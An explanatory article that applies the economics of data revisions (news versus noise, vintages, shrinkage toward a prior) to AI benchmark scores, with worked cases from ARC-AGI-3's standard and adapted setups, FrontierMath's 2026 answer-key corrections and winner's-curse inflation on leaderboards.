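# Judging AI progress when benchmark scores are later revised or found contaminated

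## How economic data and AI benchmark scores are revised

Statistical offices publish estimates of output, employment and prices, then revise them for years. Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models, also change after publication. Test authors correct their answer keys, discover that a model was exposed to the questions before the test, or rebuild the scale on which they report results. Economists have studied revisions since the 1950s, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

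Estimates of American economic growth in the first quarter of 1977 show how large revisions can be. In May 1977, the government first estimated that real output, the quantity of goods and services produced, adjusted for price changes, had grown at an annual rate of 5.2%. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, tracked this estimate through every quarterly edition of the data up to February 2004. It rose as high as 9.6% in 1981 and 1982, but was 4.9% in the last editions, slightly below the first estimate. An economic historian using the 1982 data would have described a much stronger quarter than one using the 2004 data.

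### Why statistical offices publish early

Governments, central banks and firms have to make decisions before complete data on the last quarter are available, so statistical offices publish estimates from incomplete samples. *Forecasting with Real-Time Data Vintages* (Croushore, 2010) describes the British routine, which is similar to the American one. The statistical office reports gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces within its borders) in the month after a quarter ends, then revises the figure in each of the next two months as more of the sample comes in. Once a year, it uses the much better information in firms' annual reports to revise the previous several years together. Every five to ten years, it makes a larger revision, with a new base year for prices or new methods. Economists call this a "benchmark revision", a term unrelated to AI benchmarks.

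GDP estimates can change substantially within a month of their first release. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis. A month later, with more complete source data, it revised the fall to 6.2%, according to a trade-press report, MDM's *Fourth-Quarter GDP Fell 6.2% in Latest Estimates* (2009).

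Some changes come from redefinition rather than late returns. Until early 1992 the headline American measure was gross national product, which counts what a country's residents produce wherever they are; after that it was GDP. Croushore and Stark (2001) point out in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* that the gap between the two tends to keep the same sign, so it does not average out over time. Replacing one measure with the other changed what statisticians measure, so it is not evidence that the old figure was a bad estimate of the old quantity.

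The Bureau of Economic Analysis's switch to chain weighting in 1996 is harder to classify, because it was partly a redefinition and partly a better measurement. Before then, American statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. That distorts growth in years far from the base, because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. Chain weighting keeps updating the prices, so the choice of base year no longer affects growth rates. The new index was conceptually different from the old one, but it also removed a known bias.

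### Reading a table of revisions

A vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. The first release is the first published value for a period, and latest-available data are the values after all revisions so far. A revision is a later value minus an earlier value for the same period. For the first quarter of 1977, the revision from the first release to the 1981–82 peak was +4.4 percentage points, but the revision from the first release to the 2004 vintage was only −0.3. Comparing only the first release with the 2004 vintage would therefore miss nearly all of the movement.

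Economists arrange vintages in a table, with the date of each vintage across the top and the period measured down the side. The example below, from Croushore and Stark, shows the average annual percentage growth of real business fixed investment in the United States. This is firms' spending on buildings and equipment, adjusted for inflation. Each vintage is the last one before a comprehensive revision of the national accounts.

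| Period | Nov 1975 | Nov 1980 | Nov 1985 | Nov 1991 | Nov 1995 | Aug 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End 1969 to end 1974 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| End 1974 to end 1979 | – | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| End 1979 to end 1984 | – | – | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| End 1984 to end 1989 | – | – | – | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| End 1989 to end 1994 | – | – | – | – | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Each row of the table shows how the estimates for one period changed over time, and each column shows the data available on one date. Data available in November 1995 showed investment growth rising from 1.0% a year in the late 1980s to 5.7% in the early 1990s. By August 1999, the revised data showed a rise from 1.1% to 2.7%, an increase about two thirds smaller. Croushore and Stark attribute the revision largely to chain weighting and its effect on computers, which the old method had valued at their much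 higher 1987 prices.

Each column also mixes figures that have been revised for very different lengths of time. In the August 1999 vintage, the entry for the early 1970s had been through about twenty-five years of revisions, and the entry for the early 1990s fewer than five years. The most recent figures in the latest-available data are therefore the least settled, and these are the figures people check for a change of trend.

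The size of revisions varies by series. Corporate profits are revised dramatically, consumer prices hardly at all, and interest rates never. Even averages over several years can change substantially. Croushore finds that estimates of annual US output growth over five-year periods changed by as much as 0.6 percentage points between the 1995 and 2001 vintages of the data. Croushore also notes that British data from early 1995 showed the economy growing at 0.9% a year over the first half of the decade, while data from September 1998 showed 1.4% for the same years. Only some revisions are predictable from the first release, and economists have formal tests to identify them.

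### The Philadelphia data set

An ordinary database shows none of this because it holds only the latest column. In the early 1990s, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, began collecting the missing columns, called vintages. Their bank ran the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which gathers predictions from around the country, and researchers kept presenting new statistical models that they said beat the survey. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had built and tested their models on data that had been revised many times, while the forecasters had only the figures published at the time. With the old vintages, anyone could run a new model on the data available in, say, August 1968 and see how it would have done then.

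The data set took years to build. It has one snapshot for each quarter, starting in November 1965. Each snapshot shows the figures as they stood on the 15th of the quarter's middle month, close to the survey's deadline, and goes back to 1947. Student interns typed in most of the data from old publications. These often didn't include the release dates of revisions, so the researchers had to work out whether a number had appeared in, for example, the second or third week of February. They checked the entries by testing whether the components of output added up to the total, and by plotting growth rates to catch typing errors.

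The index of leading indicators shows why old vintages of data are worth collecting. The US Commerce Department built the index from several economic series to give early warning of recessions. In the November 1995 vintage, it falls before every recession. In the September 1974 vintage, it is rising steadily, although a recession had begun ten months earlier. The department responded to that failure by changing how it built the index, and in the December 1989 vintage the rebuilt index predicts the 1973 recession well. Croushore concludes that the index gave no warning in real time, but Robertson and Tallman found in 1998 that it had some value for forecasting real GDP even with the data available at the time. Economists needed old vintages to investigate this, because the latest version had been redesigned after the index missed a recession.

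### How a benchmark score is made

An AI benchmark begins with a set of items: exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles. For each item the authors write down a reference answer, or some other check of success, such as a program that tests whether a piece of code works. Evaluators then run a model on the items inside a test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, token limits and software around the model. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words in which a model reads and writes.) A grader, usually a program and sometimes another AI model, compares each attempt with the reference answer. In the simplest case it awards one point or none, and the score is the average:

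score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where n is the number of items and gᵢ is the mark on item i. On a test of 50 items, each one is worth two percentage points.

Late returns are the most common cause of revisions to economic data. They don't affect a benchmark score, because the evaluators have all n marks on the first day, but four other things can change.

Benchmark scores can change or become unreliable for several reasons. The answer key can contain errors, so that evaluators have to regrade every model, as they did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The model may also have been exposed to the questions before the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, for this reason, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reports top scores only on unpublished task sets. Evaluators can also replace the set of items or the scale. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came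 from a harness, not the model* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in September 2026 with harder tasks and more private tests. Finally, the test setup can differ between runs, so that the same model gets two scores.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts a model into small turn-based games with no instructions, so the model has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

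In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it selects. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Any developer can switch these features on.

OpenAI pressed for provider-specific settings on ARC-AGI-3 in summer 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The Decoder reported that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and in July OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without such settings makes comparisons fair. Both sides have a reasonable case. A buyer who will use the model with all its features on may care more about the adapted score, while someone comparing models from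 different companies needs them tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize undertook to report both the standard and adapted scores from September.

Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can exaggerate progress. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one when it came out in September. A widely repeated comparison set the 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup, a gain of 92 points. With both models on the standard setup, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had mixed the two setups.

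The choice of setup can change which model leads. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, well above GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table with one figure per model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The gap between 70.3% and 100% is not strictly a revision, because neither number corrects the other. The closest economic parallel is the gap between national product and domestic product. Both are legitimate measures, but one is consistently higher than the other, so a series that switches from one to the other partway through will show growth that never happened.

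Companies also revise AI scores after publishing them, sometimes within hours. According to The Next Web, Fortune reporter Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. The model's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by that evening, and later 4.2% again. A rival model's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the setup and the run. Forlini did on a small scale what Croushore and Stark did for the national accounts, and could do so only because someone had archived the page. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested making it a norm for companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

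Evaluators can disclose the test setup on the day they publish a score, but it may take months to discover that the answer key was wrong or that questions had leaked. By then, forecasters will have judged their predictions against the score, and the size of their errors will depend on which version of it they used. Developers will have decided how strongly to safeguard the model. Given that a score may change, what can anyone justifiably claim from it on the day it is published?

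## What a revision says about the first estimate

How far to trust a first estimate depends on the kind of error in it. Economists usually sort revisions into news and noise, as Mankiw and Shapiro did in *News or Noise?* (1986). They described two extreme ways for a statistical office to make an early estimate. The office can use everything it knows to make the best forecast of the final figure, so that later revisions reflect only news, meaning information nobody had at the time. Or it can publish whatever its incomplete sample shows, including sampling and clerical errors. Those errors are noise, and later revisions remove them.

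*Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2008) gives an example of the choice. Suppose an office's sample suggests that GDP grew by 1.2%. The office also knows that employment grew by 1.5% and productivity has been growing by 1.0%, which together point to GDP growth of 2.5%. National income, meanwhile, rose by 0.8%. If past data suggest giving 1.2%, 2.5% and 0.8% equal weight, the best forecast of the final number is their average, 1.5%. The office's later revisions will be news if it publishes 1.5% and noise if it publishes the raw 1.2%.

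### Telling news from noise

If a revision r is news, then

final = first + r, with r uncorrelated with the first release.

The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so var(final) = var(first) + var(r), and the final figures vary more than the first releases. Good forecasts likewise vary less than the outcomes they predict, because a forecaster who can't yet tell how strong a boom is will name a figure closer to the average.

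If the first release contains noise e, then

first = final + e, with e uncorrelated with the final value.

Now var(first) = var(final) + var(e), so the first releases vary more than the final figures. The revision, final minus first, equals −e. Since the first release contains +e, the revision is negatively correlated with it, so unusually high first releases tend to be revised down and unusually low ones up.

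Two regressions, each fitting a straight line through past revisions, separate the cases:

final − first = a + b × first

final − first = c + d × final

Under news, a and b are zero, because nothing in the first release helps to predict the revision. Under noise, d is zero. Clements and Galvão (2019) explain in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that a value of b clearly different from zero rules out pure news, and the same result for d rules out pure noise. Some series fail both tests. If a series passes both, there is too little information to decide between news and noise.

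Variability alone is a weaker guide to reliability when comparing two measures of the same thing. Economists choosing between GDP and gross domestic income, which adds up earnings instead of spending, used to treat the more variable measure as less reliable. Fixler and Nalewaik (2007), in *News, Noise, and Estimates of the "True" Unobserved State of the Economy*, dropped the assumption that the extra variation is all noise, since a series can also be smooth because it leaves information out.

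### What economists found

Mankiw and Shapiro studied quarterly growth in American gross national product from 1976 to 1982, and took the figures available in February 1985 as final. The table gives the standard deviation of each successive estimate, in percentage points at an annual rate. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

| Estimate | Before adjusting for inflation | After adjusting for inflation |
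|---|---|---|
| 15 days before the quarter's end | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 15 days after | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 45 days after | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 75 days after | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Final | 5.7 | 4.6 |

The final figures varied most, as expected if revisions reflect new information. The regressions were also consistent with this. Early estimates did not predict the total revision to the final figure, and adding interest rates and share prices did not improve the prediction. The small revision between the 45-day and 75-day estimates was predictable, but Mankiw and Shapiro thought this might be a statistical accident.

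Unpredictable revisions can still be large. If the estimate made 15 days after a quarter's end showed no real growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2%.

Early figures for the money supply, by contrast, behaved like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggested that the difference might come from how officials produced the numbers. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis met to evaluate and adjust the output estimates before release. The Federal Reserve both measures the money supply and tries to control it, so it may have been reluctant to apply judgment to its own figures.

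Later research found more noise, especially outside the United States. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, ran the first regression on seven large economies. It explained 2% of the variation in revisions in the United States and 62% in Italy. For Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, information available on the day of the first release explained about half the variation in revisions. In Japan, the last growth figure before a national election overstated growth by about one percentage point more than figures for other quarters did. They found no such effect in the other six countries.

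Later studies found more problems with first estimates, even in American data. *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (Aruoba, 2008) found that revisions to major US series were biased, large and predictable from information available at the time. *Are Revisions to State-Level GDP Data in the US Well Behaved?* (Mitchell and Shiroff, 2025) found that first estimates of state growth were poor forecasts of the later figures in every state except Georgia. Clements and Galvão cite tests on 25 American series, of which nine looked like news, seven looked like noise and nine fitted neither description clearly. Mankiw and Shapiro had only 28 quarters of data and a handful of predictors, and they warned that their tests might miss some predictability. Their result is good evidence that the early output figures were not mostly noise, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have improved on them.

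Revisions can also stop being predictable once someone notices the pattern. Croushore reports that after researchers found revisions to industrial production predictable, the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the data, and the pattern disappeared.

### How to read a first release

If past revisions were news, a reader should take the first release at face value and attach a range to it, based on the size of those revisions. If they were noise, the reader should move the first release towards a prior, meaning the value they would have expected without it:

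best estimate = prior + k × (first − prior)

To find k, suppose that the prior is the average of the final values. The estimate then misses the final value by k × e − (1 − k) × (final − prior). Since e is uncorrelated with the final value, the average squared miss is

(1 − k)² × var(final) + k² × var(e),

which is smallest when

k = var(final) / (var(final) + var(e)).

If the first release has no noise, k is 1 and the release needs no adjustment. k falls toward zero as noise increases, and the reader should largely ignore a very noisy release. The first regression also gives k, because under noise its slope b equals k − 1.

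On an invented benchmark, the final scores of comparable models average 60, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the errors in first releases have a standard deviation of 4. Then k = 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.8. The best estimate for a new model with a first score of 75 is 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 72, so the expected revision is three points downward. For a model with a first score of 50, the best estimate is 52. If the revisions were news, the best estimates would stay at 75 and 50.

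A reader who knows more about the model can use a better prior, which gives a noisy score less weight. Clements and Galvão start from a prediction based on the previous period, and replace var(final) with the variance of the final value around that prediction. Suppose a prediction based on the model's predecessors is 70, with a standard deviation of 3. Then k = 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, and the best estimate is 70 + 0.36 × 5 = 71.8.

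Benchmark scores should often behave like noise, because evaluators normally publish the raw average. They don't adjust a surprising score towards what the model's predecessors would suggest, the way a forecaster at a statistical office might. But the noise model can fail when the answer key has errors. If a tenth of the items on a test have wrong reference answers, so that every correct attempt at them fails, a model that should score 50 gets 45, and a model that should score 90 gets 81. Correcting the key raises the higher score more, by nine points compared with five. Shrinking the 81 towards a lower average would therefore move it in the wrong direction.

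Few benchmarks have enough history to estimate k well. Correcting one answer key might change twenty models' scores at once, but those twenty revisions share a single cause, so they provide much less information than GDP revisions from twenty separate quarters.

### Redefinition

Both regressions assume that the first and final figures measure the same thing. That assumption fails if the measure is redefined. Mankiw and Shapiro give the example of a decision to start counting homemakers' work in national product.

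Applying the tests anyway gives nonsense. Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test, all measured perfectly. The developers then replace the tasks with harder ones, and the scores become 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The first regression gives b = −0.5, which looks like very heavy noise with k = 0.5. A reader who trusted it would have marked the best model down from 80 to 70, although 80 was correct. The second regression gives d = −1, so the data fail the noise test as well. If the developers had instead made the test easier and every model had gained ten points, the old scores would look biased.

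For this reason, Mankiw and Shapiro used series that the Bureau of Economic Analysis had put on consistent 1980 definitions. When they extended the sample back to 1968, some results no longer fitted the news hypothesis. They suspected errors in the corrections for changed definitions, or the change of base year, although the bureau's methods might also have improved since then. Croushore also warns that bias seen in hindsight can come from redefinitions that nobody could have predicted. *Testing for News and Noise in Non-Stationary Time Series* treats such changes separately because they affect a whole vintage at once.

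When a benchmark has been rebuilt, evaluators can run some of the same models on the old and new versions. The difference between each model's two scores shows how much of an apparent change comes from the new tasks.

### Why record scores tend to be too high

First published benchmark scores can be accurate on average while record-setting ones are too high, because a model reaches the top of a ranking partly through ability and partly through luck.

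Suppose two models each have a true score of 70, and luck independently raises or lowers each measured score by two points with equal probability. Each model scores 70 on average, but the higher of the two scores is 72 in three cases out of four, and 68 only when both models are unlucky. The winner's average score is therefore (3 × 72 + 68) / 4 = 71, one point too high. With five such models, the chance that all are unlucky is one in 32, and the winner's average score rises to almost 71.9.

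Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art") using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Their snapshot covered 173 models, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. They drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the gap to the size of the full test, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high.

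This 0.9-point difference was larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in a leading group but could not determine their order from the test. This is a good reason to doubt many individual claims to first place, but a much weaker reason to doubt the year's total gain, because inflation in the top score cancels out if it was about the same at the start and end of the year.

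Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On the full benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

"Too high" here means higher than the model's average score would be across many similar sets of tasks. Testing the model on new tasks can reveal this inflation, but regrading the same answers on the same 500 tasks cannot. Keeping the tasks private doesn't help either, because the inflation comes from luck in which tasks were chosen.

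Developers can also create a selection effect by choosing which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes produce a ranking. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few favored companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best. In their simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. They also found, by entering models in the real Arena, that submitting several versions could improve a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical.

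The winner's curse arises only when first estimates contain noise. If revisions are pure news, the expected revision is zero for every first release, including the highest, so selecting the quarter with the strongest reported growth creates no bias. For the same reason, a reader who has already shrunk a noisy score towards a well-chosen prior should not lower it further because it is a record.

### Where the comparison with GDP fails

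*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) explains that the Bureau of Economic Analysis can't measure the accuracy of its GDP estimates directly, because nobody observes true GDP. The bureau studies revisions instead, on the view that each one brings the estimate closer to the truth. From 1999 to 2022, revisions from the first estimate of quarterly real GDP growth to the latest averaged zero, but their typical size, ignoring sign, was 1.2 percentage points at an annual rate.

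The bureau has good reason to trust its later figures because they use fuller data. Clements and Galvão note that extrapolated trends supply 25% of the components of the first GDP estimate, but only 13% by the third, two months later. The improvement is even clearer for employment. According to *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (Pinheiro and Quinlan, 2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimates payrolls from a sample covering about a third of jobs. Once a year it realigns the figures with near-complete counts, mostly from unemployment insurance records that cover about 97% of the workforce.

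A later benchmark score has no such built-in advantage, because evaluators have the result for every question on the first day. Waiting can make a test worse, because its questions and answers spread online and later models are more likely to have trained on them. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn the answers this way, but it may find them if evaluators rerun it with web search.

When a company withdraws an old model that only it can run, outside evaluators can't test it again, so a revised table covers only the models still available. The losses may be uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena removed fewer closed models than open ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes this finding in its criticism of such rankings. Anyone with the hardware can still run an open model after its removal, but the model's place in the ranking no longer updates.

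Many benchmark revisions do improve the measurement. A corrected answer key gives credit for right answers that the old key marked wrong. A larger set of similar tasks reduces the effect of luck. Xu and colleagues show that the inflation of the top score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so using four times as many tasks would roughly halve the inflation. In these cases the later score deserves more trust, just as a later GDP figure does. But the reader has to know why the score changed, because a later date alone is not evidence of a better measurement.

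If evaluators saved a model's answers, they can grade them again with a corrected key even after the model no longer exists. They have to be able to run the model to score it on a larger set of tasks.

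## When the answer key is corrected

A model can solve a problem and get no credit if the benchmark's reference answer is wrong, the question leaves out an assumption, or the checking program rejects correct answers. The last of these also affects SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose that a share e of the items is unwinnable, meaning that the grader rejects every correct answer. A model that can really solve a share p of the problems then scores

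score = p × (1 − e).

If a fraction e of the answer key is wrong, a model with a true score of p loses p × e, so stronger models lose more points and the gaps between models shrink. When e is 0.4, a ten-point gap in true scores becomes a six-point gap. No model can score above 1 − e, and scores stop rising as models approach that ceiling. A reader who believes 100% is attainable will mistake this limit of the test for a slowdown in progress.

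This assumes that faults are equally common in easy and hard problems. If the faults are mostly in the hard ones, weaker models lose fewer points, because those models would have failed the hard problems anyway.

Models can still pass some faulty items. If a model gets credit on a share q of them, then

score = p × (1 − e) + q × e,

and the loss is e × (p − q). A model might make the same mistake as the author, or the fault might make the problem easier than intended. If q is larger than p, faulty items raise the score. This can happen to weak models on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that guesses at random will match a quarter of the wrong reference answers, while a model that knows every correct answer will match none.

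### The two versions of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of 350 original mathematics problems built by the research organization Epoch AI, is the clearest recent case. The 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are research-level. A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large whole number or a symbolic expression. Each answer earns one point or none. Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems and reports scores on the rest.

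After early second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI estimated that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 needed correction, and compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark. Errors could go unnoticed even in the published problems. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported that the first public example made no sense as stated, and the problem's author confirmed that it contained a faulty formula.

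Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page it has kept online. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded saved answers and found that five model configurations had been right. The other had an error in the problem statement, so the saved answers were unusable and Epoch AI had to run models again. It reran only models that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the corrected problem.

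A much larger correction began on May 11, 2026, when Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems, all but 12 of them in Tiers 1–3. It removed another 12 problems, seven of them from Tier 4 and the other five from the lower tiers. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and the removals left 338.

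Tiers 1–3 had errors in 43% of problems and Tier 4 in 38%, so the hardest problems were not the most error-prone. If models could not get credit for any faulty problem, the highest possible scores on version 1 were about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4.

Many of the errors were apparently small. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, abvx lists lost signs, answers off by one, and correct solutions wrongly copied into the checking code, but gives no source. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". When the grader accepts only one exact answer, a wrong sign in the answer key makes it reject correct answers.

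### The same models on both versions

Epoch AI announced that all scores were higher on FrontierMath version 2 and that models ranked similarly. According to its posts, collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it produced new scores for only a selection of notable models, so few models have a published score on both versions.

The table shows Tier 4 scores for two GPT models and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician. The GPT models' version 1 scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The other figures are from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article whose version 2 scores come from a secondary leaderboard.

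| System | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) | Change (points) | Rank on version 1 | Rank on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | 48 | 75.6 | +27.6 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6 | 78.0 | +38.4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4 | 72.5 | +37.1 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 barely changed, from 4.2 points in version 1 to 5.5 in version 2. The co-mathematician's 8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro became a deficit of 2.4 points, or one problem. But the co-mathematician's version 1 run had no limit on computation, unlike the other models' runs, so some of its original lead may have come from the test setup. The version 2 scores also have margins of error of about seven points, which is too large to rank the three.

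GPT-5.5 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 52.4% to 87.7%, which the ceiling formula explains well. With e at 43%, a model that can solve 87.7% of the problems should score about 50% on version 1 if it gets no credit on faulty items. GPT-5.5 Pro's extra two points would mean it got credit on about one faulty item in 20.

The formula works less well on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 of the 48 unpublished problems on version 1 and 32 of the 41 on version 2. Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in the tier, so at least one of the 13 additional solutions was to a problem it hadn't changed. Luck or a difference in test setup must account for part of the gain, but we can't tell from the table how much. To separate that part from the effect of the corrections, someone would have to regrade the old answers where only the key was wrong, and report results for corrected and unchanged problems separately.

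The published margins of error covered luck in the choice of problems but not mistakes in the answer key, so they did not indicate that a revision this large was possible. For example, Epoch AI reported a score of 38%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, for Gemini 3 Pro on Tiers 1–3.

These revisions also don't fit the economists' two categories, news and noise. Under the simple formula, the revision equals the first score multiplied by e / (1 − e), so regressing revisions on first scores would give a positive slope, about 0.74 for Tiers 1–3. News would give a slope of zero, and noise a negative one. A reader who knew e should have divided each score by 1 − e. But before the audit, a reader would have used an e of about 5%, and raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score only from 52.4% to 55%.

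### Which earlier claims survive

Earlier claims about how much of the test a model could solve turned out to be wrong. In spring 2026, it seemed that the best GPT models could solve about 50% of Tiers 1–3 and less than 40% of Tier 4. The corrected figures are close to 90% for Tiers 1–3 and 80% for Tier 4.

Claims of a slowdown are also doubtful. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50.0% on Tiers 1–3 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%. If the ceiling was 57%, that gain was about a third of the seven points GPT-5.4 Pro had left to gain. It looks small only when measured against a maximum of 100%.

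An earlier study by Epoch AI shows how a faulty key can look like a limit on the models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that 165 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved at least once by any model. Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 points. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all failed. It guessed that repeated runs of all the available models would level off below 70%. It allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach.

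The audit leaves little room for that 20%, because the 57% of problems that models had solved and the 43% that were faulty already add up to the whole test. Some of the solved problems may have been faulty ones that models passed anyway, so the total doesn't prove that models had solved every sound problem. But models will fail an impossible problem however many times they try, so the ten failures and the levelling off are weak evidence about what GPT-5 could do.

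The same article cited Epoch AI's projection that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. No model could have reached 70% on version 1 without passing many faulty items. On version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the day of release, 18 days before the deadline.

Claims about individual problems are more likely to survive a correction. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. If that problem was sound, the solution still counts. The same post compared the model's results on the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see (25% solved) and the 20 that it could not (55%), and found no statistically significant difference. The comparison needs to be repeated on version 2, because faulty problems could have created or hidden a difference if they were unevenly split between the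 two groups.

The ranking also stays broadly the same, but only when both scores come from the same version. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2 of Tier 4, ten points above GPT-5.5 Pro's 78.0% on that version. The lead looks like 48 points if the 88% is compared with the 39.6% that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 Pro in April, before the correction. A table can still mix versions long after a correction. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* puts GPT-5.5 Pro in eleventh place with its old 39.6%, though the other scores listed are from version 2. Its 78.0% would tie it for seventh.

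Tier 4 no longer separates the best models. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%) in a run that began on August 30, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, declared the tier saturated. A month later GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41. That perfect score is also evidence that the corrected key leaves no problem impossible to get right, though it doesn't rule out faults that make a problem too easy.

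### One-sided audits

Faults that make problems too easy are harder to find, because people usually look for errors among the problems a strong model fails. Checking failures first saves a lot of expert time, since a strong model's failure is a reasonable sign that the item is faulty, but it finds only the errors that lower scores.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items, but 10 of its 40 failures should have been passes and six of its 60 passes should have been failures. Its true score is 60 + 10 − 6 = 64. Reviewers who check only the failures will raise its score to 70. Their changes are all correct, but they make the score less accurate, because it was four points too low and is now six points too high.

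The size of this bias depends on how easily a model can pass an item it hasn't solved. This is difficult on FrontierMath, because a model is very unlikely to guess a large whole number and will match a wrong reference answer only by repeating the author's mistake. The bias should be larger on multiple-choice tests.

Undeserved passes do occur on FrontierMath in another form. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved its record-setting Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem was easier than its place in Tier 4 suggested, but an audit of failures would not have included it because the answer was correct.

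Epoch AI described its 2026 audit as a review of the whole benchmark, not just the problems models had failed. Even so, all the published scores that can be compared rose, and most of the known faults involved correct answers that got no credit. For the January correction, Epoch AI reran the misstated problem only for models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain from it. They would probably have failed the problem anyway, and rerunning every old model costs money, but this choice could widen the gap between strong and weak models and could not narrow it.

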